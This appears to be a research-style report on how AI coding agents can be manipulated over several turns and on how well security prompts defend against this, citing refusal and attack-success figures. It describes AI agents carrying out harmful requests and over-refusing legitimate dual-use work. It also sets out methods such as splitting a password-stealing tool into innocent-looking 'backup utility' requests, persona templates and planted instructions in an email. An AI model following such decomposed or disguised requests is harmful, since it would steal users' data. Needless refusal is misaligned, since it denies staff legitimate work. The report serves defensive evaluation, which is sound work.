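# Multi-turn manipulation of AI coding agents: the risk that remains after prompt-level defences

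## Coding agents, security prompts and manipulation over several turns

A coding agent is a language model that does programming work by reading and editing files, running commands and using other tools in a loop. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are well-known examples. Older coding assistants only suggested code and left the rest to a person. Google Cloud warns in its documentation that an agent generally runs with all the privileges of its user, so it can read, change or delete anything the user can. A company that offers such an agent to staff or customers therefore has to plan for users who ask it for something harmful.

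The easiest way to protect a coding agent is to add a security prompt, a passage on which requests to refuse and how to recognise them. The company that runs the agent (the operator) puts this passage in the system prompt, which it places before every conversation and which users cannot edit. This takes no retraining or extra software, but it may not be enough. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems*, a Google study (Roshan and Nagesh, 2026), found that a coding assistant with such a prompt failed in 2.60% of single-turn attacks but in 46.88% of attacks spread over several turns.

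### One turn of the loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), written by an OpenAI engineer, explains how a coding agent handles a developer's request. Suppose the request is to fix a failing test. The software around the model, known as the harness, combines the operator's instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a note on the current folder and the developer's message into one long text, which it sends to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, here to run the test. The harness runs the test, appends the output to the text and queries the model again. Now that the text includes the error message, the model may ask to open a file, then to edit it, then to run the test again. The loop stops when the model writes a message to the developer instead of requesting another tool call.

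Tool calls are central to the question of prompt-level defence. In a tool call, the model only writes text, and other software acts on it. The programmer Simon Willison illustrates this with a request for the weather. The model writes a short marked-up phrase with the name of a function and a city, and the harness extracts that phrase from the reply, runs the function and pastes the result into the next prompt.

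Bolin defines a turn as everything from a user's message to the agent's closing reply, which can include hundreds of tool calls. "Multi-turn" therefore refers to the number of user messages, however much work the agent does between them. The harness sends the earlier messages and tool calls along with each new message, so the model can in principle connect the fifth request with the first. The context window limits how much text the model can take in at once, and Codex replaces the history with a shorter version once a conversation passes a set length. A user's early requests may then remain only in condensed form, while the operator's instructions, which are sent in a separate field, stay intact.

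### Where the security prompt acts

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLSHIELD*, a study of security prompts for coding agents, write the loop as two equations:

$$a_i = M(P \oplus h_{<i}), \qquad o_i = \mathcal{T}(a_i)$$

Here $M$ is the model, $P$ the system prompt and $h_{<i}$ the history before step $i$; the sign $\oplus$ joins pieces of text. From these the model produces an action $a_i$. The tools $\mathcal{T}$ carry it out and return an observation $o_i$, which joins the history for the next step. A security prompt changes the first equation:

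$$a_i = M(w \oplus s \oplus P \oplus h_{<i})$$

The term $w$ is a fixed preamble with instructions to refuse harmful requests, and $s$ describes particular threats and their signs. The second equation does not change, so if the model writes a harmful command despite $w$ and $s$, the tools still execute it. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code similarly distinguishes between instructions in a prompt, which "shape what Claude tries to do", and permission rules, which the software enforces and which determine what Claude may do.

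Within the first equation, a security prompt has real advantages. It is present at every step, even late in a long task. Wu and colleagues load the full text before the session begins, because a malicious opening message could otherwise sway the model before it had read the policy, or induce it to skip the policy altogether. The prompt can also have some priority over other text. Codex labels each piece of a prompt with a role, and Bolin lists the roles from highest to lowest priority as system, developer, user and assistant. But the model itself has to apply that ranking. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes such markings as an attempt to lay a distinction between instructions and data over a technology that "inherently does not distinguish between the two".

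Security prompts depend on the user being unable to edit them, which needs checking before anyone relies on them. This condition holds when a company hosts the agent on its own servers, but it may not hold on a developer's own machine. For example, the configuration in the user's home folder can set which file the Codex command-line tool reads its instructions from, so a malicious user might replace those instructions.

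### Direct attacks and hidden instructions

In a direct attack, an agent's user makes the malicious request. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party hides harmful instructions in an email, web page or file that the agent reads while working for an honest user. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) tested both on coding agents that controlled a robot arm. In one direct attack, the user told the agent to write a prohibited slogan on a whiteboard. In one injection, an email falsely stated that a joint of the arm could turn only 40 degrees, and the agent lowered the configured limit from 320 degrees to 40, which left the arm with a fraction of its reach.

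Injection and direct attacks call for different defences. Under injection the user is honest, so a defender can compare each action with what the user asked for. That comparison doesn't help against a direct attack, because the user wants the harmful action, so the defender has to judge the request itself. In *EvoSafeHarness* (2026), which reports on defences tailored to particular models and domains, 105 of 1,050 attacks still succeeded against the defended agents. Of those, 66 were direct, though the share varied by domain. The discussion from here on is about direct attacks and includes injection only where a measurement or defence applies to both.

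A threat model describes an attacker's goals and abilities. Wu and colleagues give the attacker two possible goals. One is harmful execution, in which the agent itself runs a command that steals or destroys data, and the other is harmful generation, in which the agent writes a working malicious program that the attacker can use anywhere. The attacker can send any request, reword it and pose as someone else, and may know that a security prompt exists, but cannot alter the system prompt, the harness or the model. Wu and colleagues tested only fixed rewordings, so their results do not cover adaptive attackers, who change the attack after seeing how the defence responds. Conversation makes adaptation easy, because the attacker learns something from every refusal before sending the next message.

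### The password copier and the backup utility

An employee might ask their company's internal coding assistant for a tool that copies colleagues' saved passwords. This is the simplest kind of direct attack, because a single message openly states the purpose. With a security prompt that mentions stolen credentials, the assistant can easily recognise the request as harmful.

Now the employee starts again and asks for a "backup utility". The first request is for a program that copies settings files to a shared folder, as an ordinary backup program would. After the assistant has written it, the employee asks to extend it to all the computers in the department, and later to copy a wider set of files. That set includes the location where saved passwords are stored. The finished program does what the password copier would have done, although nobody has mentioned passwords.

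That second conversation combines two techniques that can also occur separately. Multi-turn manipulation spreads a direct attack over several messages, so that no single message has to look malicious. A disguised request presents a malicious request as a legitimate software function, which Roshan and Nagesh call a "functional wrapper". The employee could have made a disguised request in a single turn by describing the entire backup utility in one message. Or the employee could have used several turns with hardly any disguise, by asking openly for the password copier and, after a refusal, spending ten messages claiming to be an authorised security tester. A security prompt that works well against one technique may work poorly against the other, and an evaluator who tests them only in combination cannot tell which one got past the prompt.

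Xu, Feng and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Harmful Intent Dissolves into Technical Detail* why the disguise suits programming so well. A prompt can describe a series of legitimate operations without stating their combined effect, so the agent has to infer the consequence from incomplete information. For example, copying files and connecting to other computers on the network are each legitimate, but combining them can be harmful, depending on whose files they are.

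An honest system administrator might send the same messages. Such a request is dual-use, meaning its result can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. If the assistant refuses the administrator's request on safety grounds, that is over-refusal, and if this happens too often, some of the company's staff will soon work around the assistant. So a security prompt that blocks every backup utility is not a solution either.

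A published refusal rate may be a poor guide to how an agent would handle a conversation like this one. In *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, Young and Moody (2026) reviewed thirteen public collections of 100 to 12,662 prompts that test whether models decline to write malicious code. Some collections pose single requests, while others split a task over several turns or follow an agent through a whole run, so their refusal rates are not directly comparable. Young and Moody also warn against the common mistake of treating "code security" benchmarks as refusal tests. Many of these benchmarks measure whether a model's code contains accidental flaws when the request is innocent, so a good score on them is not evidence of how the model would treat the employee with the backup utility.

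### Where a defence can act

Between the employee's message and the stolen passwords there are five places to intervene.

| Place | What happens there | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Model training | The developer of the model trains it to decline harmful requests | The model's developer |
| Prompt | The operator adds text about which requests to refuse | The operator |
| Input filter | A separate classifier reads a request before the agent starts work | The operator |
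| Runtime check | A separate component inspects an action before the tools carry it out | The operator |
| Permissions and sandbox | Fixed rules and the operating system limit which files, commands and network addresses the agent can reach | The operator, or whoever administers the machine |

A prompt-level defence is protection consisting only of text the model reads, such as the security prompt or a reminder that the harness attaches to each tool result. Training also works through the model's own behaviour, but a company that rents a model over the internet cannot retrain it. The defences in the other three rows operate outside the model and can block something regardless of what the model writes.

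Wu and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3, an input filter that uses a second, smaller language model with 8 billion parameters to sort requests into hazard categories. The filter would probably catch the password copier, but it has less to detect in the backup utility if it reads each message alone.

The Auto-review feature of Codex is one example of a runtime check. When the agent attempts an action that its restrictions forbid, a separate agent assesses the request. OpenAI says this assessment covers the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely impact. A simpler check is available in Claude Code, where an administrator can install a hook, a small program that runs before a tool call and can deny it. Anthropic specifies that the permission rules can still block a call that the hook approves.

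Teaching slides from UT Austin reduce permissions and sandboxes to two questions: what can the agent touch, and when must it ask? A sandbox limits what the agent can touch. The operating system enforces this limit, and it holds even when the model is wrong about what it is doing. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex by default runs commands without network access and can write only within the current workspace. An approval policy requires the agent to stop and ask for permission before certain actions.

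Direct attacks expose a weakness in both the approval requests and the sandbox. By default, Codex sends approval requests to the user, who in a direct attack is the attacker and will approve them. The sandbox confines what the agent does, which helps against harmful execution but much less against harmful generation, because the agent can write the backup utility inside the sandbox and the employee can then run it elsewhere.

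### Refused, failed or succeeded

An attack on an agent can have three outcomes: the agent refuses, it tries to do what the attacker wants but fails (perhaps because its program crashes), or the attack succeeds. Sun and Zhang define these outcomes so that they don't overlap. They count a response as a refusal only if the agent declines, or explains the danger and waits for confirmation, before anything unsafe has happened.

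The timing matters because an agent can refuse and do harm in the same run. ASB, a benchmark of attacks on agents, counts an attack as successful whenever the agent calls the harmful tool, even if the agent also refuses. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026) found that 5–28% of the successes under this rule also contained a refusal. The same transcript can therefore count for or against the defence, depending on the scoring rule.

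The usual headline figure is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that achieve their harmful goal. It means little unless the reader knows whether it is measured per attempt or per goal. If the employee fails four times and gets the password copier on the fifth attempt, the rate is 20% per attempt and 100% per goal. The refusal rate is the share of requests that the agent declines on safety grounds. It cannot be inferred from the success rate, because attacks can also fail without being refused, often in large numbers.

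In tests by Wu and colleagues, GPT-oss-120B completed only 7.4% of the harmful execution requests under one version of their security prompt, against an average of 46.7% for the other five models. Yet it refused just 0.1% of them and attempted the remaining 92.5% but failed. Its refusal rate also varied between harnesses. With prompts that each covered a single type of threat, it refused 0.1% of requests in one harness and 93.3% in another. The attack success rate alone would not have shown this difference, which may be partly because the two harnesses require different formats for tool calls.

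Sun and Zhang recorded no refusals in their robot experiments, but GPT-6 Astra completed only half of the malicious-use tasks at low reasoning effort. At high effort it completed all of them. Each setting had at most eight such tasks, so the percentages are rough, but it is fairly clear that the model looked partly safe at low effort only because it was clumsy, and that more reasoning fixed this.

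An agent may avoid doing harm without noticing the danger. *Beyond Direct Access* (2026) classified failed attacks that had tried to make an agent use a particular resource. With GPT-5.5, safety concerns explained 50.7% of the failures. In another 41.3%, the agent never used the resource and gave no clear safety reason. *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (2026) examined harmful steps hidden in skill files, documents that extend what an agent can do. Agents mostly overlooked or skipped the harmful step, and some declined it as irrelevant to the task. A program that searches transcripts for refusal words would misclassify those refusals as security decisions.

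The difference between refusal and failure matters in practice to a defender because a failed attempt shows that the agent was willing to comply. If the backup utility crashes, the employee can paste the error message into the next turn, and coding agents are built to fix errors. A better model may make the same attempt and succeed. An attacker can also get past a refusal by applying pressure or rewording the request, but that requires overcoming the defence rather than just fixing a bug.

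### What remains

Residual risk is the likelihood and severity of the harm that remains once a defence is in place. The NCSC uses the term for prompt injection, which it says "cannot be fully mitigated with a product or appliance", as The Record reported. In the NCSC's view, organisations must therefore manage the risk through design, build and operation. Roshan and Nagesh apply the term to disguised requests that still work after a security prompt has stopped the plain ones.

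Wu and colleagues give the idea a mathematical form. For an agent $A_s$ with security text $s$, they define

$$R_{\text{mal}}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim X_{\text{mal}}}\big[\text{Harm}(\tau(A_s, x), x)\big]$$

where $x$ is a malicious request, $\tau$ is the full record of what the agent does in response, and $X_{\text{mal}}$ is the range of malicious requests that the agent meets in real use. The best security prompt makes this expected harm as small as possible while the probability of refusing an honest request stays below a limit $\varepsilon$ that the operator chooses. A benchmark can only approximate $X_{\text{mal}}$, since nobody knows in advance what attackers will ask. Harm also needs a scale. A copied folder of display settings and a copied folder of passwords each count as one success in an attack success rate, but the second may open every account in the department.

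## Writing the security prompt

An operator writing a security prompt has to decide how specific and how long to make it, how many threats to cover, and when the model should read it. A short warning takes minutes to write but leaves the model to work out what counts as harmful. Detailed rules specify what to look for, but they make the prompt longer, miss threats the writer did not think of, and may wrongly flag honest users.

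### Reminders and delimiters

The simplest security prompt is a reminder to be careful. In *RedCode*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested five reminders on a coding agent running on GPT-3.5. The shortest told the agent only to be safe, while the longest also told it to assess code before running it and to replace risky commands with safer ones. With the longest reminder, the attack success rate per attempt fell from 79% to 62% when the attacker supplied harmful Python code, but only from 88% to 83% when the attacker described the same program step by step in plain English.

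One-line reminders are still unreliable with newer models. In *NameTrap*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied an attack in which a third party renames variables in public code so that an agent working on that code adds a security flaw. They added a sentence telling the agent to avoid known types of vulnerability. Average attack success across 30 combinations of model and harness fell only from 22.3% to 19.2%, and success rose in 15 of the 30. Some of the rises are probably noise, and some of the falls may be too.

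More explicit reminders can work well against indirect prompt injection. In *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), explicit instructions against injection cut average attack success from 58.2% to 14.3%. The tasks were selected because undefended agents did badly on them. Delimiters, which mark where each piece of outside content begins and what kind of content it is, lowered the attack success rate by 32.5 percentage points.

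In a direct attack, the harmful instruction comes from the user, so delimiters are little help and the security prompt has to describe the harm itself. When Wu and colleagues tried a delimiter method called Spotlighting against harmful requests, 64.2% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 66.2% without a defence.

*CARI* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares a general warning with an explicit policy. In its injection attack, a service run by a malicious colleague returns error messages that contain harmful instructions. With a general warning that such messages may be unsafe, the attack still succeeded in 94.7% of attempts against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 66.0% against GPT-5.4-mini. A policy that listed restricted kinds of operation, such as reading secrets or changing permissions, cut these rates to 6.0% and 11.3%, but it also blocked a lot of legitimate work.

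Security text varies widely in length and position. Anthropic attaches its reminder to the results of file reads. The prompt in the Google study was roughly 500 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process). Wu and colleagues tested prompts about five times that length against direct attacks.

### How SkillShield writes the rules

Wu and colleagues had a language model write their prompts, using a procedure called SkillShield. It starts from either known attacks or recorded failures.

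To write rules from known attacks, the procedure gives the model each attack in a collection and prompts it to name a concrete check that would have stopped it. The answer becomes a rule with signs that are easy to match, such as a command, a file path or a sequence of library calls. To write principles from recorded failures, the procedure first runs an undefended agent on the same attacks and keeps the runs in which the agent complied. The model then explains why the agent accepted each request and writes a principle that covers the attacker's intent, the signs that reveal it and the reason it is harmful.

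Wu and colleagues give both versions for an attack that reads a sensitive file and sends it over the network. The rules based on known attacks list protected locations and network libraries, and flag a file read followed by an upload. The principle based on recorded failures is that reading a sensitive file and transmitting it counts as theft, even if the user calls the program a generic upload utility, an excuse the undefended agent had accepted.

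A rule based on known attacks would catch the final request from the employee with the "backup utility" if the rule listed the folder that holds saved passwords, but it might miss the same folder under another name. A principle about intent depends less on names, but it is harder to audit and might lead the agent to refuse an administrator who wants an ordinary backup.

The procedure next merges the rules into one document:

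1. It splits the list of rules into chunks of 2,000 characters.
2. The model receives the current draft and one new chunk, and returns a revised draft that combines them.
3. The procedure cuts the draft to 10,000 characters, or about 2,400 tokens, and moves on to the next chunk.
4. It stops when the draft reaches 9,000 characters, because further rounds tend to replace old rules instead of adding new ones.

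Rules late in the list may therefore never reach the prompt, and rules early in the list may disappear in a later revision.

Finally, the procedure adds a fixed instruction to refuse harmful requests entirely rather than write a "safe" version. Agents often replace a malicious web address with a harmless one, which gives the attacker a working program that needs only the address changed. When the fixed instruction was removed in a test on DeepSeek V3.2, attack success fell slightly, by at most 1.7 percentage points. But the generated text has its own section on refusal, so this test shows only that the instruction doesn't need to be repeated.

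A prompt costs about $0.10–0.50 to generate, so it is cheap to update when new attacks appear. Running it costs more because it adds 2,100–2,400 tokens to every model call. Wu and colleagues estimate that this is 2.4–12% of the tokens in a ten-step session, but they seem to count the prompt only once.

Loading the full text at the start, as Wu and colleagues do, seems worth those tokens. An operator could save them by loading the text on demand. Under the usual format for skill files, the model at first sees only a name and a short description, and opens the full document when a request seems relevant. But a disguised request is designed to look unrelated to security, so the model may not open the document when it is needed.

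### The RedCode tests

The attacks came from RedCode, the benchmark Guo and colleagues used in their reminder tests. One part, RedCode-Exec, tests whether an agent will carry out risky operations, such as deleting a system file or sending a sensitive file to a server. The agent works in an isolated container, and a script then checks whether the harm occurred, for example whether the file is gone. The other part, RedCode-Gen, consists of 160 unfinished functions, each with a description of the malware it should become.

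RedCode-Exec also includes code that is merely flawed, such as programs with predictable random numbers or a missing default case. Guo and colleagues count an attack as successful if the agent runs such a program when asked, although many operators would not want their agent to refuse.

Wu and colleagues used 27 categories of execution request with 30 cases each, and presented every case in four forms: plain code, code with a persuasive introduction, a short summary and a step-by-step description. They built their prompts from half the cases and tested them on the other half. This is a fairly easy test for detailed rules, because Guo and colleagues had created the cases in each category by asking language models for variations on a single example. The test attacks therefore closely resemble the ones used to write the rules.

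The execution success rates below count each form as a separate attempt, so an attacker who tried all four forms would probably achieve a larger share of their goals. A language model scored the severity of each malware program from 0 to 10.

The six models were Seed 1.6 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Ministral-3-8B, Nemotron-Nano-9B, Qwen3-Coder-Next and GPT-oss-120B. None is a flagship model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The main tests used mini-SWE-agent, a simple harness in which the model writes shell commands as ordinary text. Wu and colleagues repeated some tests in OpenCode and Pi, two harnesses with structured tool calls, using the four models that could operate them reliably.

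### Coverage against detail

Wu and colleagues compared security prompts written for all threats, for a group of related threats, and for a single threat. Every prompt had the same maximum length, so covering more threats left less room for each. The table shows averages over the six models in mini-SWE-agent.

| Defence | Execution attack success, rules from known attacks | Execution attack success, rules from recorded failures | Malware severity (known attacks / recorded failures) |
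|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt for all threats | 43.6% | 40.1% | 0.58 / 0.70 |
| One prompt per related group | 36.2% | 35.4% | Not tested |
| One prompt per single threat | 14.5% | 10.1% | 0.42 / 0.42 |

Without a defence, 67.4% of the execution attacks succeeded and malware severity averaged 3.37; a second undefended run gave 66.2% and 3.28. The input filter Llama Guard 3 reduced the success rate to 42.7% and the average severity to 1.40. The broad prompt therefore did about as well as the filter against harmful execution and better against malware, without requiring a second model. However, Llama Guard 3 is a general-purpose filter whose 14 categories include defamation and elections, so a filter built for coding agents might do better.

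Wu and colleagues got the 14.5% figure by loading, for each attack, the prompt written for that type of attack. Most operators don't know in advance which type they will face. Matching the prompt to the attack is realistic for a narrow service that faces one known threat, but a company's general coding assistant could receive any of the 27, so the figure for the broad prompt is the relevant one.

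The broad prompt's effect also varied widely around its average, depending on the threat. With rules from known attacks, the prompt reduced attack success from 62.9% to 16.8% for network attacks such as sending data out, and from 66.5% to 40.0% for access to files and sensitive data. For insecure code, such as weak cryptography or missing checks, the rate fell only from 72.9% to 66.8%. A company worried mainly about stolen data would therefore get more than the average protection.

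The effect of a security prompt can depend as much on the harness as on the text. Single-threat prompts from known attacks reduced average execution attack success from 71.3% to 27.4% in OpenCode and from 65.2% to 27.4% in Pi. But Seed's rate in OpenCode fell only from 67.2% to 57.0%. With single-threat prompts, Seed refused 68.0% of execution attack requests in mini-SWE-agent but only 21.5% in OpenCode. An operator therefore can't assume that a prompt that works in one harness will protect the same model in another.

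### The model that failed without refusing

GPT-oss-120B distorts some of the averages for mini-SWE-agent. Under the broad prompt based on recorded failures, it attempted almost every harmful request but rarely succeeded. It had refused 9.2% of execution requests without a defence, so the prompt made refusals rarer.

The prompt must have changed the model's behaviour, but not in the way it instructed. The model can follow such rules, since it refused most requests in OpenCode and Pi with single-threat prompts. In mini-SWE-agent, it may also have tried to decline, but in a form that the scoring did not recognise, or the long prompt may have disrupted its ability to write valid commands. The published rates fit both explanations, so an operator would need to read the transcripts to tell them apart.

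In the table, rules from recorded failures have a small advantage at every scope, but without GPT-oss-120B, rules from known attacks do better for both the broad and the group prompts. On DeepSeek V3.2, 34.1% of attacks succeeded against the broad prompt from known attacks, compared with 52.7% against the one from recorded failures. For single threats, rules from recorded failures did better on all six models. A writer who needs broad coverage should therefore probably start with known attacks.

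### Length and merging

Wu and colleagues tested the effect of prompt length by giving DeepSeek V3.2 single-threat security prompts of 2,000 to 10,000 characters. The shortest contained mostly general safety advice, which was enough to protect against openly malicious requests to write malware, but not against harmful operations that looked like ordinary programming. Adding specific rules improved protection up to about 6,000 characters. Beyond that length, the success rate of execution attacks stayed within half a percentage point of 5.3% for rules based on known attacks and 3.5% for rules based on recorded failures.

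That plateau may not apply to broad prompts. Wu and colleagues offer a simple model of why a broad prompt misses attacks:

$$D \geq \max\left(0,\; 1-\frac{c\,L/\bar{\ell}}{|\mathcal{S}|}\right)$$

Here $D$ is the share of attack patterns that the prompt misses, $L$ the prompt's length, $\bar{\ell}$ the average length of a rule, $c$ the number of patterns that each rule catches and $|\mathcal{S}|$ the number of patterns the prompt should cover. A prompt of 10,000 characters has room for about 100 rules of 100 characters. Wu and colleagues estimate 20 patterns for each of the 27 threats, 540 in total. If each rule catches 2.55 patterns, the prompt covers 255 of them and misses about 53%. If the prompt had to cover only one threat, 100 rules would be more than enough for its 20 patterns.

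The model illustrates the trade-off but is weak evidence for it, because Wu and colleagues chose the value 2.55 to match the 52.7% attack success they had measured. With the same numbers, the model predicts that eight rules, or about 800 characters, would cover a single threat, but measured protection kept improving until about 6,000 characters. The model also predicts that a broad prompt would benefit from more space, but Wu and colleagues left this for future work.

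A longer prompt also gives the model more rules to follow. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) gave five models between 10 and 160 rules for a short essay. With 80 or more, the models almost never followed all of them. A security prompt doesn't need the model to apply every rule at once, because a malicious request usually concerns only a few. But *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) points out that no error appears when a model drops an instruction. An operator who adds a rule therefore has to test whether the model still applies the old ones.

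How the rules are combined also affects attack success. Wu and colleagues tried joining the single-threat prompts within each group instead of repeatedly rewriting them, then cut the combined text to 10,000 characters. Execution attack success averaged 26.5%, compared with 36.2% for the rewritten version of the same length. Joining kept concrete details about tools, paths and sequences of actions that rewriting had removed.

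Wu and colleagues say that joining recovers 59% of the gap between the broad and the single-threat prompts, but part of that gain comes from covering a group of threats instead of all 27. Among group prompts alone, joining closes 9.7 of the 21.7 percentage points between the rewritten version and single-threat prompts, or a little under half. It helped five of the six models and made Seed worse, and with so few models the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.094). Still, a writer can easily try keeping the specific rules instead of relying on a tidy summary.

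### Threats without a rule

No collection of attacks is complete, so an agent will face threats that the prompt's writer did not foresee. To simulate this, Wu and colleagues left one threat at a time out of the material for the broad prompt, then tested the resulting prompt on that threat. On DeepSeek V3.2, 43.9% of these attacks succeeded, compared with 34.1% when the prompt had covered the threat and 79.0% without a defence. Much of the protection therefore carried over to new threats, at least within RedCode.

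Group prompts were less effective outside their own group, where attacks succeeded 44.8% of the time with rules from known attacks and 53.0% of the time with rules from recorded failures. An operator who can predict which kind of attack to expect may gain from a narrower prompt, but loses that advantage if the prediction is wrong. Broad coverage is safer for a general-purpose assistant.

### The same request in a different frame

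An attacker can also change how a harmful request is presented without changing the request itself. Wu and colleagues tested a fixed persona template, which gives the model a role in a hypothetical scenario and discourages it from refusing. The security prompts had not been designed to counter this template.

| Defence (prompts use rules from known attacks) | Execution attack success, original requests | With persona template |
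|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2% | 68.3% |
| One prompt for all threats | 43.6% | 51.5% |
| One prompt per related group | 36.2% | 47.1% |
| One prompt per single threat | 14.5% | 35.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 42.7% | 43.2% |

The template barely affected undefended agents, which already complied with most requests, but it removed much of the protection the prompts had provided. Against single-threat prompts, attack success more than doubled. Joining specific rules no longer helped much, as the joined group prompts averaged 46.6% and the rewritten ones 47.1%. Concrete rules may depend too heavily on the wording of the attacks they came from.

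Llama Guard 3 was almost unaffected. Prompt Guard 2, a much smaller filter that looks for manipulation, allowed only 0.2% of the persona attacks to succeed, but 67.6% of the original requests. It detected the persona template rather than harmful content, so it offered almost no protection against requests without the template.

Protection against writing malware held up better. With the persona template, average severity was 0.44 with the broad prompt and 1.65 without a defence. The lower undefended score shows that the template also made the attack less effective at producing malware. A second technique, which hides key words in pictures made of text characters, also weakened the attacks. It reduced execution success without a defence to 47.4%, so the 34.6% with the broad prompt is a smaller improvement than it appears.

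Fixed templates test an agent less severely than an adaptive attacker would. Wu and colleagues also did not test multi-turn manipulation, so their results don't show whether an agent would apply its rules to a harmful program that a user requests piece by piece.

### The cost to honest users

To measure over-refusal, Wu and colleagues gave each of the six models 731 ordinary software tasks from the SWE-Bench Pro benchmark. When the security prompt contained rules drawn from known attacks, the models refused an average of 0.11–0.14% of the tasks on safety grounds, depending on the scope of the prompt. The highest refusal rate for any model was 0.68%, or five tasks.

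Rules drawn from recorded failures carried a higher risk of needless refusals. Qwen3-Coder-Next refused 16.3% of the tasks (about 119) with the failure-based group prompt for insecure code, but only 0.27% with the corresponding prompt based on known attacks. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to the principles drawn from failures, which describe broader warning signs that ordinary tasks can share. Such overlap seems especially likely for insecure code, since many honest programming tasks consist of repairing faulty software. An average over six models would largely hide such an outlier, so an operator needs to test the exact combination of model and prompt.

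Even the low rates are weak evidence about dual-use requests, because few ordinary programming tasks resemble an attack, while an administrator's backup utility may look just like one. Fu and colleagues tested dual-use requests by pairing each attack with a legitimate request that needed the same or a similar operation. With the general warning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 100% of the legitimate requests and GPT-5.4-mini completed 88.7%. Under the researchers' explicit policy, these rates fell to 60.7% and 20.7%.

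The policy worked best where the attack had a distinctive pattern. One attack trapped the agent in a long loop of pointless retries, and a rule against such loops stopped it every time without blocking any of the matching honest requests. Rules about passwords, network access or file permissions often blocked honest requests along with attacks, because the operation alone does not show whether the person asking for it has the right to it.

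A refusal rate also doesn't count honest users' tasks that the agent accepts but does badly. Wu and colleagues showed the models only the task descriptions and did not let them complete the work. In the injection tests by Nguyen and colleagues, explicit security instructions raised task completion by 42.4 percentage points for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and lowered it by 16.9 points for Gemma-3-12B. An operator has to let the agent finish honest users' tasks, including some that look suspicious, to measure how a security prompt affects those users.

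## Testing single requests with and without the prompt

The basic test of a security prompt is to send an agent the same requests with and without the prompt. Training already leads most models to refuse many malicious requests, so an operator who tests only the protected agent may credit the prompt with refusals that would have happened anyway.

The requests should include malicious ones, such as the openly worded password copier, benign ones, such as fixing a failing test, and dual-use ones, such as the administrator's backup utility. The evaluator then follows four steps:

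1. Keep the model version, harness, tools and starting files the same, so that the security text is the only difference between the two conditions.
2. Run every request several times in each condition, since a model may refuse a request once and accept it the next time.
3. Grade all the transcripts by the same rules, ideally without telling the grader which condition each one came from.
4. Report the refusal rate for malicious requests next to the success rate for legitimate ones, in both conditions.

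Either rate alone is easy to maximise, since an agent can refuse every attack by declining all requests, or avoid turning away honest users by accepting all requests. A prompt that only makes the agent more cautious raises refusals of malicious requests and lowers successes on legitimate ones. If both rates rise, the agent has become better at telling the two kinds of request apart.

### Four models, two defences

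Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, includes a paired test of this kind. Anthropic gave four models the standard Claude Code tools and two sets of requests. One set had 49 malicious requests, such as writing malware, flooding a website with traffic or monitoring people without their consent. The other had 61 dual-use or benign requests, such as running network reconnaissance tools or analysing data from a penetration test, an authorised attempt to break into a system. Each request ran ten times per model in each condition, so each model had 490 malicious and 610 dual-use or benign runs per condition.

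The first condition had no defences. The second had two prompt-level defences. The model received the Claude Code system prompt with additional instructions, and whenever it read a file, the result included a reminder to consider whether the file was malicious.

| Model | Malicious requests refused, without → with defences | Malicious runs not refused, out of 490 | Legitimate requests completed, without → with defences |
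|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 83.20% → 99.59% | about 82 → 2 | 91.75% → 95.59% |
| Opus 4.5 | 77.80% → 97.35% | about 109 → 13 | 93.07% → 96.52% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 63.06% → 95.10% | 181 → 24 | 96.56% → 98.20% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 69.39% → 96.73% | 150 → 16 | 84.92% → 86.07% |

The defences cut the number of runs in which the agent did not refuse by 87% to 98%, depending on the model. Anthropic counted refusals rather than working malware, so some of those runs may have produced nothing harmful.

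Success on legitimate requests also rose for all four models, by 1 to 4 percentage points, so the defences did more than make the agent cautious. Anthropic does not explain the rise, but the added instructions may have clarified which security work is allowed. If so, they worked better than Fu and colleagues' explicit policy, which blocked many honest requests.

Another possible explanation is that the two conditions differed in more than their security text. Anthropic does not specify whether the undefended runs used the ordinary Claude Code prompt or no system prompt. If they had none, the test measured the effect of the whole product prompt, not just its security text. Operators can avoid this ambiguity in their own tests by changing only the security text between conditions.

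Combining dual-use and benign requests in one success rate also makes over-refusal harder to see. If half of the 61 requests were plainly benign and Opus 4.6 completed all of those, its 4.4% overall failure rate with the defences would mean that it failed on nearly 9% of the dual-use requests. An operator whose users include security staff should report the dual-use rate separately.

### What 490 runs can show

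Ten runs of one request tell an evaluator less than single runs of ten different requests, because a model tends to treat the same request similarly each time. For $n$ requests with $m$ runs each, the standard error of a refusal rate $p$ is approximately

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{nm}\,\bigl(1+(m-1)\rho\bigr)}$$

where $\rho$ measures how alike the runs of one request are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same result). For the undefended Opus 4.6, the standard error is 1.7 percentage points if $\rho = 0$ and 5.3 points if $\rho = 1$. The margin of error, about two standard errors, is therefore somewhere between 3 and 11 points. The effect of the defences is much larger than that, but the gap of 5 points between the undefended Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 may be noise. An evaluator with a fixed budget usually learns more by adding requests than by adding runs.

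The repeated runs do help estimate how many of an attacker's goals the agent would eventually serve, since an attacker can resend a message after a refusal. The roughly 82 failures of the undefended Opus 4.6 could have come from as few as 9 of the 49 requests or from all of them, so the failure rate per goal over ten attempts was between 18% and 100%. With the defences, the two remaining failures came from one or two requests, or at most 4% of goals. The range for Sonnet 4.5 is still wide with the defences, because its 24 failures could have come from anywhere between 3 and 24 requests (6% to 49% of goals). An operator who runs this test will have a breakdown by request, which would give the exact rates.

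### Separating the prompt from the reminder

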